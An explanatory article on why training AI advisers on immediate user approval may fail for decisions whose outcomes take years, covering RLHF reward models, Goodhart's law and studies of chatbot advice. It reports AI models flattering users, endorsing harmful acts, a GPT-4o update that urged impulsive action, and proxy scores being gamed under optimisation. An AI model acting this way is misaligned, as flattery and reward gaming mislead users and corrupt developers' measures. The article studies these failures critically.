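# How AI advisers can learn what people value in outcomes that take years

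## Life-scale outcomes and the feedback AI systems learn from

A life-scale outcome is a result that unfolds over years after a decision, such as how a career, a marriage or a course of treatment turns out. Many people now consult AI chatbots about such decisions, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. Developers then train the models further on judgements of their answers, which people or other models usually make within minutes of the answer appearing. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They doubt that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. There is even more reason for doubt when the advice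 is about a career or a marriage, because the outcome has not yet happened when the answer is judged.

### How often people ask for life advice

The highest figure comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times. The document put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Kashmir Hill's 29 November 2026 article in the newspaper. OpenAI has not published the figure, so outsiders cannot check what the company counted as life advice.

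Published studies report lower numbers, mainly because they count different things. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. It counted a conversation only if someone asked what they specifically should do in their personal life, as in "Should I…?", and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

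People often cite a much smaller number, 1.9%, as the share of personal talk on ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to sort messages into 24 topics, and the 1.9% covers only "Relationships and Personal Reflection". There is no separate topic for life advice. A question about whether to have an operation would probably fall under health and self-care, and one about changing jobs under how-to advice or plain information. The 1.9% and the 15% therefore measure different things and do not contradict each other.

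The study also counted messages, while the OpenAI document counted conversations, but this difference probably explains little of the gap. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyzes Australian users in the public WildChat collection, found that conversations about health and self-care averaged 3.13 turns and those about relationships 2.96, among the longest of the common topics. Because these conversations are longer, counting messages should, if anything, raise their share.

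Categories matter more, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, were able to show with 202,590 conversations that 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated. They applied OpenAI's topic list and then a clustering method that has no fixed list. The clusters brought out uses that the list folds into broad headings: health themes took up 17.3% of the Brazilian conversations, and a separate cluster of self-reflection and emotional talk another 5.5%. One of the two researchers also read 400 conversations that the classifier had labelled as mainly expressive. Nearly all of them contained a request. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. A scheme that makes a classifier choose between confiding and asking will miss some requests for advice. (The donors were paid online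 micro-workers, many of them students, so the shares describe them and not their countries.)

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), one in ten of 5,119 US adults reported using chatbots for emotional support. Because surveys count people, someone who did so once counts as much in that figure as someone who does so every night.

Users probably ask for advice about their own lives in between one in seventeen and one in seven conversations, depending on the product and the definition. The number of these conversations that concern a life-scale outcome is unknown. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of subjective personal questions to language models, includes examples such as whether to message a friend first and whether to accept an invitation, which have few lasting consequences. But an earlier analysis by Anthropic found that people who want interpersonal advice from Claude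 are often in transition, such as working out their next career move. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, so even a small fraction of these conversations would involve many people.

### How a model learns from preferences

Ana, an imaginary user, is a 34-year-old accountant. She tells a chatbot that she has thought for two years about becoming a nurse, which would take three years of training, but can't decide whether to do it. The model could give either of two answers. Answer A praises her courage and sets out a timetable for applications. Answer B describes the three years of lost pay and the night shifts, and asks whether she is tired of accounting or only of her current firm.

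Such a question has no answer key. Lambert illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different model. A reader can prefer one, but no fact settles which is better in the way that a fact settles who is president of the United States. The standard workaround is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that human judges prefer. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem formally. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In RLHF nobody has access to the true function, so developers estimate one from human feedback and then train the model to maximise the estimate.

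The raw material is a large set of paired comparisons. A judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one, and the developer records the choice. Each such occasion is a feedback episode. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r such that the scores predict the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

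P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If Ana's two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a judge picks A is one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A score therefore has no unit and no zero. It only places an answer relative to others according to the judges, and does not represent any amount of good in Ana's life.

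Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. If the model gives A a probability of 73% and the judge picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the judge picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns whichever features of an answer are associated with being chosen.

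In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers fairly similar to those the judges saw. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what matters. Lambert notes that even at best, the score reduces many dimensions of preference to a single number.

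The judge can also be an AI. To make Claude less prone to sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them without warrant) in relationship advice, Anthropic had the model write two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. This changes the judge and the standard, but the grading still happens right after the answer. Denton and colleagues make the same point about training on written principles in general, which they say still tends to assess outputs in isolation.

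### Where the judgement falls in time

Some months before Ana asks her question, judges who have never met her compare answers to questions like hers, spending perhaps a few minutes on each pair. The developer trains the reward model and then the chatbot. Ana asks her question and reads the reply, and she may press a thumbs-up button, which on Claude's website sends the conversation to Anthropic. She then applies to a nursing school or stays where she is. She begins to find out how the choice is turning out some years later, long after all the judgements that shaped the advice were made.

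In theory, reinforcement learning can account for late rewards. It multiplies a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so a distant reward still counts for a good deal when γ is close to 1. But in chatbot training, the episode usually ends when the answer or the conversation ends. Ana's first year on a ward falls outside that episode, so changing γ would not include it.

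Quick judgements can contain information about the long run. A judge who has changed careers, or has watched friends do it, may well prefer answer B because of what tends to happen to people who never asked themselves its question. The reward model then learns from the judge's forecast as well as the judge's taste in tone and length. But the procedure has no step that corrects the forecast once the outcome is known. If most judges are too hopeful about nursing, the reward model will overrate answers that share their hope, and further comparisons from similar judges will only reinforce the error.

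### Why training on the outcome itself is hard

Waiting to ask Ana how things went, and then training on her answer, is difficult for four reasons. The result comes late, people make such decisions only once or a few times, nobody sees the counterfactual (what would have happened had the person chosen otherwise), and the person has changed by the time they judge the result.

Feedback that arrives late can be out of date. If Ana gives her verdict at 44, the model that advised her will have been replaced many times, and pay and conditions in nursing may have changed so much that her experience is a poor guide for someone asking then. Developers may also be tempted to settle for a late measurement that is easy to get. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, the software that picks the next item in a feed. When platforms looked beyond clicks to longer-term value, they mostly measured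 it by whether users kept coming back, which can go together with addiction. A developer could easily find out whether Ana still uses the chatbot at 44, but would learn nothing from that about how she likes nursing.

Delay also brings the problem of credit assignment, which is to trace a late result to the particular earlier actions that produced it. A backgammon program learns that it has won only at the end of a game, after dozens of moves, some of them bad. One solution, as Lambert recounts, is temporal-difference learning, which had its first success in backgammon. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of how promising each position s is, and after every move corrects it:

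V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next position, r is any reward received on the way, and α sets the size of the correction. Each estimate moves towards the one that follows it, so over many games information about a win or loss spreads back to the early moves that made it likely.

Unlike a board game, Ana's working life is open to many outside influences. If she is content at 44, the cause may be the advice, a good ward manager, a partner's steady income, or a conversation with a cousin the same week. Denton and colleagues argue that long-term outcomes are hard to attribute to particular model behaviours partly because users meet AI alongside many other influences. In Anthropic's sample of guidance conversations, 22% of people mentioned having sought other support, from family and friends to professionals. The advice Ana received may also have had no effect, and Anthropic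 acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

The backgammon program also plays hundreds of thousands of games, whereas Ana will retrain as a nurse once, if at all. A single result is weak evidence about the advice behind it, since good and poor advice can each turn out well or badly. Suppose good advice leads to a good outcome 70% of the time and poor advice 50% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that Ana's advice was good should become only 58% confident after learning that things went well. Telling the two kinds of advice apart by the usual statistical standards would take about ninety people given each kind. A developer with millions of users could find that many accountants, but they would differ from Ana in savings, health and temperament, and those who retrained would tend to be the ones who had reason to expect it to suit them.

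The value of retraining for Ana is the difference between how her life goes as a nurse and how it would have gone had she stayed in accounting. Even a flawless record of what happened to her would cover only one of those lives. At 44 she may be tired and short of money and still have chosen well, if the firm she left has since closed. This is a basic problem for the method described above, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes a judge who can examine both options. That is easy to arrange with two answers on a screen, but Ana can observe only the life she chose, so when she judges her decision years later, she is comparing that life with a guess about the other.

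Another difficulty is deciding who should judge the outcome, because ten years of nursing may change what Ana cares about. She may come to prize being useful to strangers and find her old wish for a predictable week fairly unimportant. Ten more years of accounting might have strengthened that wish. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning treats reward as a fixed function, in which the same situation and action always return the same number, while human preferences change with experience. In Ana's case, the decision being judged is itself one cause of the change. Longer follow-up and more users would ease the other difficulties somewhat, but not this one, because even someone with a full record of both her possible lives would have to decide whether to judge them by the standards of the accountant who asked or of the woman she became.

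## Immediate approval as a measure of good advice

Since no developer can wait ten years for Ana's verdict, training relies on immediate approval, a favourable judgement of advice that someone gives before its consequences are known. This would be good enough if people could usually recognise sound advice on reading it. The argument against relying on it starts from two premises:

1. Training makes a system more likely to produce the kinds of answer that people approve of.
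2. When the consequences of advice lie in the future, approval depends partly on how the person expects things to turn out, and the advice itself can change that expectation.

Training therefore rewards both advice that improves people's results and advice that raises their hopes. Ana might give a high rating to a careful account of what nurses earn because it helps her decide. A glowing account of how well her temperament suits the work could earn the same rating and leave her no better off.

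This conclusion is fairly modest because it does not establish which kind of advice training will favour. To show that training on approval does harm, one would also have to show that raising hopes is easier than improving results, and that neither users nor the developer's other reward signals correct for this. Both are empirical claims, and the evidence for them is mixed.

### Goodhart's law

When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen even to a measure that looks reliable. Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% superficial appeal.

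| Answer | Share before training | True quality | Superficial appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, reward is a good proxy for quality, with a correlation of about 0.88 across the answers the chatbot actually gives. But the third answer has the highest reward, so strong enough training will make the chatbot give it every time. Average reward then rises from 0.55 to 0.64, while average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40. This problem didn't show up in the initial correlation because the chatbot rarely gave the third answer before training.

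*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment with the same pattern. It used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N selects more strongly for a high score. When a learned model scored the answers, the scores kept rising with N, but true reward peaked near N = 512 and had dropped to 0.10 by N = 2,048. When the score came from executing the answers, true reward rose to 0.83.

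According to results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether a proxy fails under optimisation depends on how its errors are distributed. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme values of the real goal, a very high score usually means a very good answer, and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. For advice, the errors are hopes that exceed the person's prospects. A prediction of how Ana will feel about nursing at 44 leaves far more room for such errors than a list of application deadlines does, and nothing that happens during the conversation can reveal them.

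### Experiments on flattering advice

Early tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would go along with a user's factual mistake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models endorse what a user has done or plans to do, which is closer to life advice. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted every poster in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

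The study's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This seems to mean percentage points, since it is about the average of the three results, and the Reddit posts were selected so that the human rate was zero. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

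Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. (Their 2025 preprint had two experiments and 1,604 people.) In two of the three, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit dilemmas and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not to. In the live chats, those who received backing felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two experiments with imagined dilemmas, they felt 43% and 62% more in the right and were 21% and 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as 9% to 15% better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed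 that an AI rather than a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Ratings can therefore rise while people's willingness to mend a relationship falls. It is less certain that the flattered participants were worse off. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of those who saw no need to apologise may have been right. The study also had no neutral reply for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism in the other condition. It recorded intentions at the end of a session, so it can't show what happened to the relationships afterwards.

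Other evidence suggests that people partly see through flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decision problems each from a set of 30, such as how to divide an investment portfolio or how much money to give to another person. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the problem with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't, whereas 82% of 249 surveyed researchers had expected the chats to push them further apart. The chats also made people more accurate on problems with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the likely explanation is that users expect a chatbot to favor their leaning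 and allow for it, while still learning from the facts it supplies.

Participants also found a deliberately more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This is consistent with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared agreement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of agreement with an exaggerated amount. Approval may well rise with agreement up to a point and then fall. Training on approval would then stop increasing agreement near that point, which need not be where the advice serves people best. Most of the 30 problems had little to do with the participants' own lives, and people may find it harder to discount flattery about their marriage or their talents.

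### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude's website from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to rate each one for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs. It has value judgement distortion potential if the user hands over to the AI their judgements about what is right or what matters, and action distortion potential if they hand over decisions or actions that should express their own values. Anthropic illustrates all three with someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other roles, or get them to put job titles and pay ahead of the creative fulfilment they care about more. It might also write a cover letter that stresses qualifications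 they aren't sure they have, and they might send it unchanged.

Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

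Sharma and colleagues studied what users thought of such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential, of any of the three kinds, received a thumbs-up more often than average. Where the transcript showed that the risk had become real, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They fell below average when people had acted or judged against their own values. Some of these users, for instance, had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and came back to say "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. That fits the argument about expectations, since a false hope lowers approval only once the person discovers that it was false.

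These data cannot show that the risky features of a reply caused its high rating. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply to the same message, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and people looking for reassurance may give higher ratings in general. The pattern held in every topic area, so the mix of topics alone is unlikely to explain it, but differences between users might. The classifier was also given only single transcripts, without information about the user's real values or later life, so it measured the risk of harm more than harm itself. For similar reasons, Sharma and colleagues could not say why such conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025.

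They also tested whether a reward model (which they call a preference model) favours disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-N selection with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The prompts were artificial, and phrases such as "but you know best" sometimes influenced the automated grader. Still, the result suggests that a reward model built on broader criteria need not reproduce the bias in users' raw ratings, although this one did little to reduce disempowering replies. The effect of training probably depends a good deal on how much weight it gives to users' raw approval.

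### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

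The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's specification of model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

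The episode is only suggestive evidence about training, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The A/B test is more informative, since the users who tried the finished model liked it. Their approval would therefore have failed as a check on the model even if the thumbs data had played no part in training. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good. It also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

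### How current models score

Simple tests now find little sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried older kinds of probe, such as questions with a false premise, on recent models, and 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and probe produced no sycophantic replies. Models can still be sycophantic in longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight leading models over five messages. They scored sycophancy separately from warmth, because a model can acknowledge a user's frustration with a colleague who missed a deadline without agreeing that the colleague did it on purpose. Under sustained pressure the models tended to give in to the user, and when told to put accuracy first they became cold and dismissive instead. The test is harsher than ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and,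 where they could, kept versions that another model had already failed.

There is no clear trend in sycophancy across the industry. Anthropic reports that it has declined from one generation of its models to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no increase over time.

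### When approval is informative

None of this means that people approve of bad advice in general. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. They asked 161 people with advice-giving jobs, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers, to compare replies without knowing who had written them. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comment, and the gap widened when they imagined the person following the advice for several months and ranked the replies by long-term benefit.

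The replies were addressed to someone else, so the raters were not the ones being flattered, which removes one way approval can mislead. Their judgements of long-term benefit were still forecasts, and nobody checked what happened to the original posters. Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but concede that they may not technically be. GPT-4o scored better than GPT-5 on nearly every quality except sycophancy, so making a model less sycophantic does not by itself make it a better adviser.

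Approval is most useful when the person can check the answer. A programmer who runs a piece of code and gives it a thumbs-up is reporting that it worked. Ana can look up the application deadlines and tuition fees in an evening, and if they are wrong, her thumbs-down will be well founded. But one reply may contain both fees that she can verify and a forecast that she can't, and her single rating covers both. The low ratings from users who regretted the messages they had sent suggest that delay can also make approval more informative. Hindsight feedback, a judgement of advice made after seeing its real or simulated consequences, builds on this idea.

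Some users who approve of being told what to do may be getting what they want. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself. A patient who lets a doctor choose the treatment loses nothing if the choice suits what the patient cares about. Ana has been going back and forth for two years and may sincerely want someone to settle the matter. Discounting her thumbs-up for a direct recommendation would overrule her on how to make her own decision. But if she defers because the chatbot has exaggerated how much it can know about her future, her approval rests on a mistake, and no one could tell the two cases apart from the thumbs-up alone.

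### Modelling inconsistent choices

Developers could keep using such signals without taking them at face value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) developed a version of this idea for online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The host can't tell from the amount eaten which of these situations they are in.

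In their model, a user views items one after another, as in a social media feed. Each item costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. On reflection, the user gets an average value v from each item for as long as they still want to be there, and after each item there is a probability q that they do. There is also a probability p that an item triggers an impulse to go straight on to the next one, whether or not the user still wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive side of the user system 1 and the reflective side system 2. For a user who starts a session, these assumptions give:

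expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

When v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the user views six items on average and gains 4. If the platform makes its content more compulsive, raising p to 0.8, the average session grows to nine items but the gain falls to 1. If it makes the content more worthwhile instead, raising q to 0.9, the average session grows to eleven items and the gain rises to 9. A platform that measures only session length would count both changes as improvements. With q still at 0.8, raising p to 0.9 would turn the gain into a loss of 4, and a user who foresaw this would stop visiting. The model can therefore explain why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. It also assumes that the platform wants only what is good for the user, so the error comes from how the platform interprets behaviour, and changing its motives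 would not remove the error.

The remedy is to estimate the two influences separately. This requires some information beyond the behaviour itself, though Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount can help. A chatbot developer might ask a sample of users the next day whether they still thought a reply was good, then compare their answers with their original ratings to learn which features of a reply earn approval that doesn't last.

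For life advice, this would be a partial correction. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones and assumes that this self can judge an item's worth. That is reasonable for an evening spent watching videos. Praise would have less effect on Ana's considered opinion the next morning, but she would still have no experience of nursing to base it on.

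## What happens to people in the weeks and months after AI advice

Developers can ask people again after two or three weeks to learn what they did with the advice, which a rating given on the day cannot show. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, run at the UK government's AI Security Institute. About three-quarters of the people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot said some weeks later that they had acted on its advice. Their wellbeing had improved no more than that of people who had talked to a chatbot about their hobbies.

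### The UK trial

Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood, wellbeing and circumstances, then chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered some questions about their own situation. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot. In eight conditions, people discussed their chosen topic, and the chatbot's instructions varied in whether they emphasised safety, whether they called for concrete steps or general advice, and whether they included the participant's questionnaire answers. These eight conditions covered every combination of the options. In the control condition, people talked about a hobby or interest. Participants answered the mood and wellbeing questions again straight after the conversation and two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed any advice.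 About 95% came back for this last survey.

The control group talked with a chatbot about hobbies because a friendly chat can lift someone's mood whatever the topic. If they had talked to nobody, any benefit in the other groups might have come from the conversation rather than the advice. But the hobby chatbot also gave advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and more than half the control group later said they had followed some of it. The trial therefore has no group that went without advice, and it compares advice on personal problems with lighter advice on hobbies.

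The study first appeared in November 2025. A fourth version, dated 26 August 2026, adds two models and several thousand people. Two accounts in Japanese give its figures: Yamashita's *About 80% Act on Life Advice from AI* (2026) and the website Pahoo's *What Happened When People Asked AI for Life Advice?* (2026).

| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (UK adults) | 2,302 | 6,474 |
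| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3%, depending on the condition |
| Followed advice in the hobby group | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Followed high-stakes advice | over 60% | over 65% |
| Followed advice on a very severe problem | 62% | 64% |
| Replies flagged as potentially harmful | 0.09% | 0.33% |

The rates hardly changed, although the trial had nearly tripled in size and added a much newer model. (Participants never saw the flagged replies, because a filter caught them and the chatbot wrote new ones.) People in the August version followed health advice most often (70.9%), then relationship advice (64.5%) and career advice (61.4%). All three rates were below the overall rate, as they were in the first version, where the topic rates covered only conversations that a classifier had assigned to these topics. People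 may have followed career advice least often because changing jobs takes more arranging than going for a walk.

To measure the stakes, the researchers had a language model rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each recommendation was. In the first version, stakes made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice. This worries Luettgau and colleagues, since people would ideally be more careful when more depends on the result. But they describe most of the participants' problems as fairly low in stakes, so few participants can have been deciding something as large as Ana's change of career. And being willing to follow serious advice isn't a mistake if the advice is good.

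Nobody checked what the UK participants had actually done, and some may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) observed a decision directly. Participants decided on a donation, with their own money at stake, after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may hold firmer views about charity than about sleep or exercise, so this result does not overturn the UK figures. It does suggest that people can trust an adviser more without acting differently, and that they can probably also overstate its influence.

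### Why followers felt better

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics from anxiety to job-related mood, into one wellbeing score. In the first version, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group right after the conversation, relative to their starting scores. Two to three weeks later the gap was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. According to Pahoo, in the August version wellbeing rose slightly during both kinds of conversation with all three models and had returned to its starting level by the follow-up.

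Within the groups, however, wellbeing had improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up among people who said they had followed the advice than among those who had not. The advice may not have caused this difference, because the researchers assigned conversations at random but participants decided whether to follow the advice. Someone who is ready to make changes is more likely to try a suggestion, and also more likely to feel better three weeks later without it. Feeling better can also lead people to follow advice, since it is easier to act on in a good week. Some people may also answer every question positively, including whether they followed the advice and how they feel.

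The hobby group makes these explanations more plausible. People in it who had followed a suggestion about their pastime improved by 0.17 more than those who had not. They also said, about as strongly as the others, that the advice had made them feel better. If the gain came from solving a personal problem, the gap between those who followed advice and those who didn't should be larger among people who had discussed one. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, but the trial can't separate that possibility from a difference between people who act on suggestions and people who don't.

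A developer who trained a model on such reports would have the same problem. Ana's message three weeks later, that she had followed the advice and felt better, would count in favour of the reply, though it might reflect Ana herself more than the quality of the advice.

### What one conversation can show

In the first version, the lack of a difference at follow-up makes an average gain of much more than 0.04 over hobby talk unlikely, as well as an average loss of much more than 0.07. The effects on a few people could still be large. If the conversation led one participant in twenty to a better decision, and each of them gained 0.5, over four times the difference between followers and others, the group average would rise by only 0.025. A trial of this size could not distinguish that from zero.

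Averages could hide harm, so the researchers also looked for people whose symptoms had worsened. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition deteriorated noticeably on short scales for depression and anxiety, and the rate was about the same after talking about hobbies as after talking about a troubled marriage. Without the control group, readers might well have blamed the chatbot for the deterioration.

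The timing of a follow-up also limits what it can show. If Ana takes sound advice to retrain, at three weeks she would have filled in an application form, and in her first year she would have fees to pay and much less income. A follow-up at either point could record a loss from a choice she is glad of at 44. An early follow-up could also make poor advice look good, since being told to stop worrying and stay where she is might bring her immediate relief and then ten dull years.

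### Repeated conversations

Many people go back to a chatbot week after week, and a single-session study can't reproduce that. The main experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) ran for three weeks with 1,364 Americans. Three groups talked every other day about matters such as relationships, career decisions and habits, each with a different chatbot. One affirmed what the user thought, another stayed neutral, and the third challenged the user. A fourth group used no AI for the study.

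After each session, people with the affirming chatbot rated the conversation as more helpful, felt better and expressed stronger intentions to act on the advice than people in the other two groups. Over the three weeks, they spent no less time with other people but were less satisfied with those interactions than people with the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. According to the researchers' analysis, this was probably because they now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends and family.

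The difference is small, and the researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory. It also compares only two chatbots, so it does not show that either was worse than using none. But it is direct evidence for the worry about immediate approval, because the chatbot that people liked better after every session did worse on a measure that only a longer study could capture. In a separate experiment with 500 people who tried all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one.

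Approval can also fade with repetition. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its user, for instance through humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest. They created five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector, a pattern applied to the model's internal activity. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or public policy. Another 1,506 had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

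At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed throughout. Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month in all groups, mostly in the last week, when daily access was about to stop. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

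Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences commonly used in training systematically overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. A developer could correct for this by comparing ratings from the first and twentieth sessions, just as next-day ratings could reveal approval that doesn't last.

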